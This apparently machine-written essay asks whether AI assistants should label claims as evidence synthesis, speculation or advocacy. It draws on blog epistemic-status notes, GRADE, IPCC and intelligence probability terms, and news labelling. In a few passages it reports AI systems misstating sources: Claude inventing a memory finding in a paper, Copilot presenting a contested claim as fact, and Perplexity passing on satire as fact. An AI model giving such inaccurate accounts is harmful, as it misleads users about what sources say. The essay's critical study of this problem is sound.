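# Should AI Answers Say Whether They Are Evidence Synthesis, Speculation or Advocacy?

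## What the three labels mean

A single answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can report what researchers have found, guess at something nobody has studied, and urge the user to act. The tone often stays the same throughout, so readers can easily miss the shifts. One proposed remedy is a genre label, which identifies a text or a single claim as evidence synthesis, speculation or advocacy. Supporters hope that such labels would help readers decide what to check. Critics worry that calling a claim "speculation" may lead people to make it carelessly or expect nobody to criticise it.

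The answer below is invented, and so are the studies in it. A resident has asked an assistant, "Should our city make buses free?"

> Studies of cities that abolished bus fares mostly found that ridership rose, though many of the new passengers had previously walked or cycled. In your city, free buses might not reduce traffic much, because most people who drive to work live beyond the end of the bus lines. Even so, your council should scrap fares next year, because nobody should struggle to afford the trip to a job interview.

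The first sentence is evidence synthesis, the second is speculation and the third is advocacy. A resident who doubted the summary of the studies could check it by reading them, but that would not settle the guess about local traffic, let alone whether the council should act.

### What each kind of statement commits the speaker to

Evidence synthesis summarises what the available evidence, taken as a whole, shows. It need not be long or formal. The UK's Academy of Medical Sciences, in *How can evidence best inform policy?*, applies the term to everything from a full systematic review to a rapid summary for an emergency. In *Principles for good evidence synthesis for policy*, the Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences ask that a synthesis use the most comprehensive body of evidence feasibly available, minimise bias, and acknowledge gaps and points of contention. So the sentence about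 ridership implies both that a few such studies exist and that the studies left out would not change the picture. A synthesis can therefore fail by omission even when it reports every study it mentions correctly.

Speculation is a claim that goes beyond the speaker's evidence and is offered as possible or plausible. With the guess about traffic, the assistant commits itself only to the guess being possibly true and not ruled out by anything the assistant knows. A speculation is bad if the assistant already had evidence against it or presented it as a finding, but not merely because it turns out to be false.

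The philosopher Peter Achinstein holds that people speculate when they introduce a hypothesis without knowing that there is evidence for it. What counts as speculation therefore depends on what counts as evidence, as Schindler explains in *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book. On a common Bayesian account, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis whenever it raises the hypothesis's probability at all. Suppose the assistant would give its traffic guess a probability of 30% before learning where drivers live and 45% afterwards. The fact about drivers then counts as evidence and the guess stops being speculation, though it is still more likely false than true. Achinstein thinks this standard is too weak. He requires a probability above 50% that an explanation links the fact and the hypothesis, meaning that one explains the other or something else explains both. Such a link can hold only if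 the hypothesis is true, so a guess at 45% cannot meet the requirement and remains speculation.

Schindler is not satisfied with this definition either. Achinstein calls Newton's law of gravitation a speculation, which Schindler thinks is clearly wrong. The definition also counts people as speculating when they are merely ignorant, such as someone who refuses to believe that there is evidence for man-made climate change. Any label based on the speaker's own evidence has this problem. An assistant that has not searched the literature could label a claim about free buses as speculation even though a dozen studies had settled it. The label would accurately describe the assistant's evidence but mislead the resident about the state of knowledge. It would help to distinguish "I have not looked" from "nobody has found out". *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) makes the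 related point that a claim that a database neither supports nor contradicts may be a fluent falsehood or a true fact that the database lacks.

Advocacy is text written to win the reader over to a conclusion, whether or not its statements are true. Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes the "issue advocate" as an expert who wants to reduce people's choices, often to a single one, and the "honest broker" as one who clarifies the options or adds to them. In Pielke's example, as retold in an American Scientist book review, a visitor asks where to eat. The advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while the broker provides information on all the restaurants.

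Pielke considers advocacy essential to a healthy democracy, so the label is not a criticism. Advocates must make true statements and give reasons that actually support their conclusion, but they need not cover the other side equally, and readers need to know that. Studies alone cannot justify a recommendation. According to the Royal Society's *A glass of wine and some evidence synthesis* (2018), policy decisions also rest on personal and political values and on what is practical. Two residents could accept every study of free buses and still disagree, because one cares most about poor passengers' budgets and the other would rather spend the money on more frequent buses. Some advice is borderline. For example, "If you mainly want fewer cars, frequency matters more than price" is a recommendation, but it leaves the resident to choose the aim.

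### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant had told the resident only that ridership rose, boarding became faster and passengers liked the change. Even if all of this is true, picking those facts to win the resident over and dropping the awkward one about walkers and cyclists would make the answer advocacy, because advocacy is defined by its purpose. Whether the answer is also deceptive is a separate matter. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying by commission, which uses false statements. If the full evidence supports the same conclusion, a one-sided case need not mislead anyone about that conclusion, though it may well hide how contested the question is.

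A forecast can rest on evidence even though nobody has observed the future, because a model's track record is evidence. If a transport model has predicted the effect of fare cuts in 20 cities, usually to within three percentage points, then its forecast of a 12% rise in ridership in another city rests on those 20 results, provided that the city resembles the others. But if all 20 cities only trimmed their fares, a forecast for abolishing fares is speculative, however precise the figure, because nobody has tested the model on a change that large.

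The three labels have no obvious place for a sound inference, such as the good forecast. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a paper on detecting fabricated output from AI agents, describes a medical assistant that reports a blood pressure of 120/80 and adds that this suggests a low cardiovascular risk. The paper recommends showing both statements with different trust indicators, because the first is a measurement and the second an interpretation. A checker that can only accept or reject would either pass the inference as fact or discard it as fabrication. A synthesis can reasonably include such an inference if it shows how it was drawn, and calling the inference speculation would understate how well supported it is.

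Showing that a review made a slanted choice of studies is easier than deciding which label fits it. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined 62 reviews, published between 1969 and 1984, that discussed whether changing the fat in people's diets helps those who already have heart disease. Of the four relevant randomised trials, one, carried out in Oslo, favoured the diet and three did not. Of the 28 reviews that supported the diet, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. The 34 reviews that did not support the diet rarely left that trial out. Since 57 of the 62 reviews cited it, at least 29 of those 34 must have done so.

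These 23 reviews fail as synthesis, which a reader can establish by counting the trials they omit. It is harder to tell whether they are advocacy, because Leng's method records citations and conclusions, not motives, and some reviewers may not have known of the other trials. A reviewer who mistakenly labels a review as synthesis can write the same text as one who is covertly trying to persuade.

Users can also request advocacy. If the resident asks for the best case against free buses to prepare for a debate, the assistant will write advocacy without trying to win the resident over. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* notes that Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for what a speaker says while playing devil's advocate,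 which both sides understand the speaker need not believe. Writing such an essay differs from steering users with an agenda, which OpenAI tells its models to avoid. However, if the resident posts the essay on a neighbourhood forum, its new readers will see advocacy without knowing that someone requested it.

### Genre, confidence, source and authorship

Genre labels are easy to confuse with notices that people already attach to AI answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) studied two kinds of chatbot indicator, one for confidence and one for sources. Neither these indicators nor the notice "AI-generated" shows whether a passage is evidence synthesis, speculation or advocacy.

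Confidence is how sure the speaker is. It varies within every genre, as these invented sentences show:

| | Unsure of the answer | Sure of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence synthesis | "The studies disagree about whether free buses reduce car traffic." | "Nearly every study found that ridership rose." |
| Speculation | "Free buses might bring shoppers back to the centre." | "I have no figures, but I'm certain drivers here won't switch." |
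| Advocacy | "It may not work, but the council should try it." | "Free buses will help the poorest residents, and the council must act." |

A careful synthesis may conclude that little is known. In Leng's sample, 17 reviews described the trials as conflicting and took neither side, and Leng also reads the four trials as leading to no clear conclusion. By contrast, a doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking is an advocate who is both certain and right.

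Some labelling schemes do not separate the two. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) proposes a single set of labels for an AI system's output, computed from scores. An inference counts as "speculative" if its evidence score is below 0.05. It can count as "probable" if a score called grounded confidence reaches 0.55, or if its evidence score is at least 0.35 and its declared confidence is at least 0.45. "Speculative" therefore means weakly supported, and the set has no label for a well-supported passage written to persuade. The paper says that its labels summarise a computation and do not establish that a claim is correct.

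An assistant's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the assistant is right. If an assistant makes 100 claims with 80% confidence and about 80 turn out true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 do, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 95 do, it is underconfident by 15. A single answer shows very little about calibration. When a writer for Plus, a mathematics magazine, asked ChatGPT for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, it answered Malabo with 99% confidence. Testing that figure would require many answers given with the same confidence, of which about one in 100 should be wrong if ChatGPT is well calibrated. Calibration applies only to claims that events or records can prove true or false, so it can be measured for a forecast such as "ridership will rise" but not for a recommendation such as "the council should scrap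 fares".

Most people express confidence in words instead of percentages. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "it is likely that". An honest hedge reflects a doubt the speaker has. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of disregard for truth in language models, has a separate category for "weasel words" such as "many experts say", which sound authoritative but give the reader nothing to verify.

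The source of a claim is where the speaker got it. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a design that distinguishes a claim's source from confidence in it. Each claim carries confidence scores from at least two separate methods and a tag showing whether it came from the model's own parameters, a retrieved document, a derivation from other claims, or something the user said in the conversation. The software assigns the tag based on how it produced the claim, so no model has to judge the wording.

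Even a perfect record of where an answer's claims came from would not show which label fits it. A retrieved sentence about free buses may come from a transport journal or a campaign leaflet. An answer can also name a real source and misreport it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written in community workshops, and it did not look at memory.

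"AI-generated" is a notice about authorship. It is a form of identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI or with AI-generated text, and it would apply equally to all three sentences of the bus answer. Academic practice already keeps such notices separate from other kinds. The University of Saskatchewan's library guide *Beyond the prompt* distinguishes citation, which shows where words or ideas came from, from disclosure, which explains how the writer used AI. In *The CARE approach for academic librarians* (2025), Leo Lo, the university librarian at the University of Virginia, calls the piece a "commentary", lists its references, declares the use of ChatGPT for copyediting and alternative sentence structures, and states in another note that the research used no data. By contrast, the "epistemic status" notes at the top of some blog posts may put confidence,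 sources and effort into one line.

### Lo's four types of answer

Lo's commentary also introduced a way of sorting AI answers that comes close to genre labelling. Lo (2026), in *How to know if you can trust an AI’s answer to your question*, presents it to general readers under the name "answer typography". Each of its four types calls for a different check:

- **Factual** answers make claims that a reader can check against a source, such as the year of a university's founding.
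- **Interpretive** answers build on evidence that allows more than one conclusion. The reader should ask what the answer left out.
- **Constructive** answers are things made to order, such as a eulogy or a cover letter, which the reader judges by purpose, audience and voice.
- **Strategic** answers concern what to do, and depend on the goals and circumstances of the person asking.

In the 2025 commentary, the last type, strategic answers, meant plans and procedures, such as how to study for an exam. By 2026 it included answers to questions like "Should I take a daily aspirin?", so it now fits the question about buses more closely.

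Lo sorts answers into four types by what they do for the reader. These types don't correspond to the three genres, and none is reserved for speculation or advocacy. An interpretive answer may be a careful synthesis or a slanted one. The requested essay against free buses is both constructive and advocacy. A strategic answer doesn't have to advocate anything. When Lo searched for advice on aspirin, Google's AI warned of the risks, recommended a medical professional and offered more tailored information if Lo provided details such as age and bleeding risk. That answer is closer to what Pielke's broker does than to what the advocate does.

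The two schemes agree that the kind of statement can change in the middle of an answer. Lo's article describes a search on how much screen time is too much for teenagers. Google's AI first gave a limit of two hours, then said that paediatric guidance puts more weight on the quality and context of screen use, so a question that looked numerical turned out to need interpretation. Lo leaves readers to notice such shifts, whereas a genre label would make the assistant announce them. Readers can often see that a sentence recommends something, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the assistant searched for evidence before writing it, or whether the company running the assistant had instructed it to persuade.

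## How researchers and analysts mark the status of what they write

Writers told readers how far to trust a text long before AI assistants existed. Bloggers put an informal note at the top of a post. Medical researchers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts use fixed terms with written definitions, and newspapers print "opinion" above a column. None of these schemes uses the three genre labels, but each addresses part of the same problem. Researchers have tested a few of them on readers.

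### From belief tags to status notes

The bloggers' custom goes back to muflax, a pseudonymous writer who by 2011 was putting an "epistemic state" on the pages of a personal website ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). In *Epistemic State*, muflax explained that the tags were a way to keep old texts after a change of mind without visitors mistaking them for current opinions. The tags recorded whether muflax still believed a text, partly believed it, or had never believed it.

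Gwern Branwen, who publishes long research essays at gwern.net, borrowed the idea and replaced the tags with probabilities. Branwen's *About This Website* lists eight words for these, from "certain", "likely" and "possible" to "unlikely" and "impossible". Each word shows how well supported an essay is, or how likely its main ideas are to be right. For pages where a probability makes no sense, Branwen kept muflax's "log" (a plain record of data or links) and "fiction", along with "emotional" for personal writing that the author does not endorse. Other tags show how complete a page is and how important its topic is, on a scale from 0 to 10. An essay can therefore be finished, important and "unlikely" at once, because Branwen thinks an unlikely idea is worth examining if the potential payoff is large enough.

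Issa Rice uses almost the same scale as Branwen. In *Belief*, Rice argues that putting a page on one's own site implies believing it strongly enough to publish it, which probably makes people reluctant to publish unconventional ideas. A tag such as "possible" weakens that implication. A companion page, *Status*, lists the kinds of document on the site, including posts that argue for a position, reference tables, and "ignorant thinking" pieces, which reason from first principles without deep reading. These categories are closer to genres than Branwen's probabilities are. Rice never turned them into tags, noting that a piece can start as one kind and become another, and that simple labels may not be precise enough.

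Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, dropped the fixed scale and wrote whatever seemed to fit. The custom then spread to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, and to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. Writers outside these communities adopted it too, including Krycho, a software developer who argues in the blog post *Epistemic Status* that the need to always seem confident leads to "hot takes" and to arguments in which nobody dares lose face.

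The notes below are real. The first two come from Slate Star Codex's *Toward A Predictive Theory Of Depression* (2017) and *Why Were Early Psychedelicists So Weird?* (2016). The rest come from a collection in the EA Forum's *Epistemic status* (2022), a guide for newcomers.

| Note | What the author declares |
|---|---|
| "Total wild speculation" | Genre |
| "very speculative, asserted with only ~30% confidence" | Genre and confidence |
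| "Writing off-the-cuff about issues I haven't thought about in a while" | Effort |
| "personal observations, personal preferences extrapolated" | Basis |
| "a rambling, sometimes sentimental, sometimes ranting" reflection | Mood |
| "engaging in highly motivated reasoning" | Bias, close to advocacy |
| "Divine revelation." | Nothing (a joke) |

Readers cannot rank these posts by reliability, because the authors are answering different questions. In his note on psychedelics, Alexander adds that other groups may already know all of this, which separates what he has not looked into from what nobody has found out. The note about motivated reasoning, from a post arguing for a meatless diet, is the only one in the table where an author admits to something like advocacy.

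The EA Forum guide recommends declaring biases, the real reasons for the conclusion, qualifications, hours of work, and who gave feedback. It argues that giving reasons helps keep people from counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose Ben believes something because Ann does, and Carla believes it because both of them do. If Ann and Ben then grow more confident on learning that Carla agrees, all three are relying on Ann's evidence. A note from Ben saying "I got this from Ann" would prevent this. The guide also warns that readers often accept a conclusion despite the note at the top, so it advises authors to repeat serious doubts in the body of the text. A commenter suggested replacing the jargon with "How sure I am of this".

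### Saying what you did

Writers who state their confidence are reporting a feeling, which readers can't check. Raemon (2016), in *Epistemic Effort*, proposed that authors report the steps they took to make sure they were right. The suggested steps range from "thought about it musingly" and five minutes of serious thought with a timer, through conversations and a literature review, to a randomised controlled trial. Raemon's own header listed five minutes of serious thought and 45 minutes of writing, and put the chance that the idea was worth trying at over 80%.

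Commenters pointed out that five minutes of thought about economics from Robin Hanson, an economist well known on the forum, might be worth more than five hours from an average undergraduate. They also noted that an author can put great effort into a theory without ever testing it, and that a slow writer might be embarrassed to admit how long a post had taken. Raemon had already foreseen that some people would make a token effort, such as trying something on a couple of people and calling it a randomised trial. The reply to the Hanson example was that readers who know an author can judge what five minutes of that author's thought is worth. That seems right for a small forum where people know each other, but it helps less with an AI assistant, since a user has little idea what "I thought about this for five minutes" would mean coming from one.

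Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked its analysts for a more thorough approach called "reasoning transparency" (Muehlhauser 2017). Under this approach, a report should open with a summary linked to the relevant sections, show which considerations matter most, and indicate how confident the author is in each major claim and what support the author has for it. This support can range from careful study of papers the author is qualified to assess, through shallow skimming, to a vague impression or a source the author can no longer remember.

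Because these indications are in the text, they can change from one sentence to the next, as they did in the bus answer. Muehlhauser gives examples from past reports. One, about a device for measuring sleep, begins "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase that would rarely appear in a scientific paper. In another, Muehlhauser guesses that a large sleep trial would cost $20 million to $50 million, then adds that the figures come from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In a third, he calls a list of about 70 reviews of insomnia treatments "fairly complete" and makes this testable in a footnote, which gives a 70% chance that fewer than five reviews of a specified kind are missing.

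All this takes time. Muehlhauser's extreme example, a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, has 125 endnotes. He thinks most analysts should not go that far.

### A fixed list or free text?

By 2018 the notes on LessWrong had become so varied that Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, suggested adding a status field to the post submission form. Authors would choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", or leave the field empty, and could add remarks. The choice would also guide replies, with exploratory posts inviting playful brainstorming and best guesses inviting serious criticism. The suggestion was partly prompted by a recent post by the blogger Sarah Constantin, who had written more confidently than she felt because she found it harder to think while making every sentence sound modest. A separate field would let authors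 write plainly and state their doubt once.

The most popular reply came from a user called quanticle, who would support the field only if authors had to choose from a list. With standard words, readers could compare posts and the software could filter them. Free text, quanticle said, had given authors a place to show "how witty and subversive they are", and quanticle mostly ignored it. Raemon agreed that joke notes were becoming more common but thought that forcing every note into a single list would lose too much. The two came close to a compromise in which authors would first pick a category and could then explain it, within 140 characters in quanticle's version.

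Vladimir Nesov compared a fixed list to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. quanticle thought the loss of nuance hurt the writer but helped the reader. Adam Zerner defended free text, arguing that even a note as brief as "Casual" tells readers that the author did little research and isn't very sure. Said Achmiz answered that such inferences require a great deal of shared culture, which even a reader who had followed the site from the start often lacked. A commenter called Slider, who had come across the notes while reading random posts, found them so confusing as to conclude, "I don't know what these people are doing, so I can't really participate".

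The case for a fixed vocabulary looks stronger here, at least where strangers will read the text, but this particular list had faults. When someone asked, Raemon had not checked whether the options fitted a sample of existing posts. Another commenter counted at least six purposes for which authors were using status notes, including legal disclaimers and instructions to the reader. A scale from "Exploratory" to "Authoritative" covers one or two of these, and it has no option for a post written to persuade.

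### GRADE in medicine

Medicine has had a fixed vocabulary of this kind for two decades. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) began in 2000 as an informal collaboration, and more than 120 organisations now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Its users rate how certain a body of evidence is, separately for each outcome that matters to a decision, such as deaths or pain.

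The rating starts at "high" for randomised trials and "low" for observational studies (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 2*). Reviewers then lower it if the studies are open to bias, disagree without explanation, address a somewhat different question, or leave too wide a range of possible effects, or if unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it, for instance, when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

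GRADE defines each of the four levels and recommends matching phrases for reporting results. The definitions below paraphrase those in *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a systematic review, and the phrases come from another review, *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*.

| Certainty | Meaning | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
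| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | "reduces the risk" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces the risk" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "may reduce the risk" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "very uncertain" |

"Probably" and "may" are therefore technical terms in a GRADE review, though nothing in the sentence alerts a lay reader to that.

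The certainty rating also depends on the exact claim. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital. The pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. If the claim is that the drugs prevent some deaths, the whole interval supports it, and the reviewers do not lower the rating for imprecision. If the claim is that the drugs prevent an important number of deaths, which the reviewers set at 10 per 1,000, the interval includes smaller effects, so they lower the rating. They would not lower it if the threshold were 5. An AI answer labelled "high certainty" would need to state just as clearly which claim the label covers.

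GRADE panels judge the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. They recommend for or against a treatment, either strongly or conditionally, and must also consider matters such as cost, fairness and how people value the outcomes. High or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation and low certainty a conditional one, according to the journal's summary of a later paper in the series, which the health information network HIFA reposted. A GRADE-style answer about buses might read, "Free fares probably increase ridership (moderate certainty). We conditionally recommend them, because we give most weight to poor passengers' budgets."

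### Probability words in climate science and intelligence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, rates confidence and likelihood on separate scales, set out in a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome: "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. The IPCC needs both scales because scientists can be highly confident that an outcome has only a 50% chance, as with a fair coin toss.

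US intelligence agencies adopted their vocabulary after a well-known failure. In 1951 an official estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was partly responsible for the estimate, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A commenter on Raemon's post about effort cited this kind of finding to warn that careful-sounding words may lack a clear meaning. Branwen's eight words also come from the language of US National Intelligence Estimates, according to quanticle.

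The current rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It gives each probability word a percentage range and bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. In an invented example, "Satellite images show 40 trucks at the base" is information, "We assume that the trucks belong to the army" is an assumption, and "The army is likely to be preparing an exercise" is a judgment. If the trucks turn out to belong to a building firm, readers can see that the judgment about the exercise has lost its support.

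Real intelligence estimates use verbs to mark judgments. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a teaching page on estimative language, quotes an estimate on Iran that begins a key sentence with "We judge with high confidence", so that readers don't mistake the prediction for an intercepted fact. Of the schemes described here, ICD 203 comes nearest to separating synthesis from speculation. Instead of labeling advocacy, it forbids analysts to shape their assessments to promote a policy.

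Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how people interpret the IPCC's probability terms in a 2009 experiment. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 reports and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed beside the term. People tended to read the terms as closer to the middle than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Access to the table did not correct this, but printing the range in the sentence brought answers closer to the official meaning. A larger study by Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and the printed ranges helped again.

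So publishing a definition is not enough, even when readers can easily look it up. Readers who already know another scale may be worse off, because official scales define the same terms differently. Under ICD 203, which intelligence analysts use, "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so a 60% chance is "likely". On the IPCC scale, which climate scientists use, the same chance is "about as likely as not". An 85% chance is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" on the IPCC scale.

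### Planned and exploratory results

Experimental scientists also distinguish confirmatory results, which come from tests chosen before seeing the data, from exploratory results, which come from patterns noticed afterwards. Suppose free buses have no effect on anyone's bus use, and researchers test for an effect in 20 separate groups of residents, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentions only a group with a false alarm will look like strong evidence of an effect.

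Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan in a public registry before they collect or examine the data. Anyone can then compare the plan with the paper and see which findings are exploratory, meaning they came from analyses that weren't in the plan. An exploratory finding may well be true, but it needs a test on new data before it deserves the same trust as a planned one. The label depends on whether the plan came before the analysis, so readers can check it without knowing what the researchers privately believed.

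### Opinion and analysis in newspapers

Newspapers are the closest precedent for labelling text by genre for the general public. In American papers, "news" labels reports of events, "opinion" covers editorials and columns that argue for a view, and "analysis" usually marks a reporter's interpretation of events. Analysis is the hardest to define, since it may contain synthesis, speculation and a fair amount of the writer's judgment. "Opinion" also has a legal meaning, which does not depend on where in the paper a piece appears.

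The Duke Reporters' Lab examined 49 American news organisations in 2017 and found that only about 40% labelled types of article, and those that did mainly labelled opinion columns. Some labels had also become outdated. The New York Times replaced "op-ed" with "guest essay" in 2021 because the old name referred to the page opposite the editorials, which a website doesn't have.

Readers need some help telling factual statements from opinions. In a 2018 survey, the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to sort five factual statements and five opinions by whether evidence could prove or disprove them. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. The statements carried no labels, so the survey doesn't show whether labels would help.

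Peacock, Masullo and Stroud tested labels on news articles in an experimental study, *What's in a label?*. About half of the participants did not notice whether their article had a label, and those who did often had trouble recalling which one. The labels did not make people trust the article more. Participants remembered a box within the story that explained the label better than a label alone above the headline. This fits Budescu's result, since in both cases the explanation helped more when it was next to the words it explained.

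### What makes a scheme work

Defining terms is the easiest part, and LessWrong's free-text notes show the problems with leaving them undefined. To protect its definitions, the GRADE Working Group asks people to meet a list of minimum requirements before saying they used GRADE, and it discourages "modified GRADE approaches". Otherwise, "moderate certainty" could mean different things in two guidelines.

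The people applying the terms also need practice. GRADE has regional centres that run workshops and graduate courses, and Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that even its users have found it hard to decide whether imprecision should lower a rating by one level or two. Training can reach guideline panels and intelligence analysts, who apply such terms as part of their job, but not most newspaper readers or most people who ask an AI assistant everyday questions. A label for these readers has to be understandable at first sight, with its definition or numbers in the same sentence.

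Even trained users stray from what a label means when nobody checks it against their work. Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared plans with published work for 27 studies that had earned a "preregistered" badge in the journal Psychological Science between 2015 and 2017. Only two had followed their plans fully. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations, 15 disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. Changing a plan can be sensible, but a reader who relied on the badge would not have known about the change. Similarly, a 2020 study by Dixon and colleagues, which the GRADE Working Group cites, found that American guideline developers were inconsistent in applying the criteria for using GRADE.

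Claesen's team could find the deviations because the plans were public and dated. ICD 203 requires internal reviewers at intelligence agencies to evaluate finished reports against its standards. Nobody does similar checks on a blogger who writes "~30% confidence" above a single essay, and even if someone did, one essay could not show whether the figure was right. Branwen's approach is more promising for checking, because using the same eight words on hundreds of pages leaves a record that someone could eventually score.

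## The arguments for and against labelling every answer

People who want AI assistants to be clearer about what kind of answer they are giving disagree about how to do it. Some would attach a genre label to every answer or every claim. Others would instead show a confidence level and a source for each claim. A third group would add nothing and have the assistant write plainly enough that readers can tell a finding from a guess. A fourth would have the assistant declare only when it is trying to persuade.

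### The free-bus answer in three designs

The original answer about free buses has 69 words. It contains a report on ridership, a guess about the effect on traffic and a call for the council to scrap fares. Genre labels would add four words, with "Evidence synthesis:" before the first sentence, "Speculation:" before the second and "Advocacy:" before the third.

For the other two designs, suppose that the assistant read one review covering 12 cities, along with the city's own travel survey. A version with confidence levels and sources might read:

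> Studies of cities that abolished bus fares mostly found that ridership rose (95% sure; review of 12 cities), though many of the new passengers used to walk or cycle (80% sure; same review). In your city, free buses would not reduce traffic much (60% sure; my inference), because most people who drive to work live beyond the end of the bus lines (90% sure; city travel survey). Even so, your council should scrap fares next year, because nobody should struggle to afford the trip to a job interview.

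A version that relies on plain wording might read:

> In the one review I read, ridership rose in most of the 12 cities that abolished bus fares, though many of the new passengers had walked or cycled before. I found no study of a city like yours, but I suspect free buses wouldn't reduce traffic much there, because most people who drive to work live beyond the end of the bus lines. I would still scrap fares next year, because I think nobody should struggle to afford the trip to a job interview, though a council that cares more about frequent service could reasonably decide otherwise.

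| | Genre labels | Confidence and sources | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 73 words | 88 words | 99 words |
| What the resident learns about the traffic claim | It goes beyond the evidence | The assistant is 60% sure, and a survey supports part of the reasoning | The assistant found no study of a similar city |
| What the resident learns about the recommendation | Its purpose is to persuade | Nothing new | It rests on a value that others may rank differently |
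| What a careless copy loses | The label | The brackets | Who "I" is |

Genre labels take the least effort, but the label "speculation" covers the whole second sentence, and half of that sentence is a fact from the city's survey. A resident who skips anything labelled speculation would miss that fact. The version with confidence and sources separates the fact from the inference, but it adds nothing to the recommendation, because no event could prove that the council "should" scrap fares. The plain version gives the resident a reason to reject the recommendation but leaves unclear whether "my guess" means 55% or 85%.

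Suppose the resident pastes the traffic sentence into a neighbourhood forum. The label is lost if the selection starts one word late, and a coloured tag may not copy at all. A note in brackets is almost as easy to cut. "My guess is that" survives careless copying because removing it takes a deliberate edit. However, "I found no study" would now look as if the resident had done the search, when they hadn't.

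### The case for genre labels

The argument for labelling every answer has four premises: readers need to know what kind of claim they are reading, AI prose contains few clues, the system is in a better position than readers to identify it, and labelling adds little burden.

Readers need to know what kind of claim they are reading because each kind calls for a different check. A resident who mistook the traffic guess for a finding, for example, might waste an hour looking for the study behind it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools that would help people judge what to trust, includes a tool for rating public figures on their record. It would sort their statements into factual claims, predictions and promises, then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the person did.

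Public broadcasters' standard for AI assistants includes a related distinction. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, lists four components of a good answer to a news question: accuracy, context, sourcing, and a clear distinction between opinion and fact. Under this standard, an assistant should attribute an opinion to whoever holds it and make clear when a judgement is its own. The standard draws on a study in which 22 broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. In one answer, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

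A critic could say that this example calls for attribution, not a genre label. Adding "according to the White House" would have fixed the sentence. None of the three labels would have fixed it, because Copilot was not weighing the evidence as a whole or guessing, and there is no sign that it was trying to persuade anyone. The broadcasters' standard also leaves the method open, so an assistant could meet it through wording alone. A critic might add that many claims, such as the boiling point of water, need no label. Supporters can reasonably reply that if an assistant labels only some claims, readers can't tell whether an unlabelled claim is solid or the assistant just failed to label it.

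A campaign leaflet has a logo, a newspaper column has a heading and a byline, and a journal article has a methods section. These clues help readers recognise what kind of text they are reading, but an assistant turns all three into the same neat paragraphs. Yezza and colleagues describe an answer in which Perplexity cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, without mentioning that the site was satirical. Another answer claimed that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. Perplexity drew the claim from a French column whose readers could see that it was satire, but Perplexity's users couldn't tell that from the answer.

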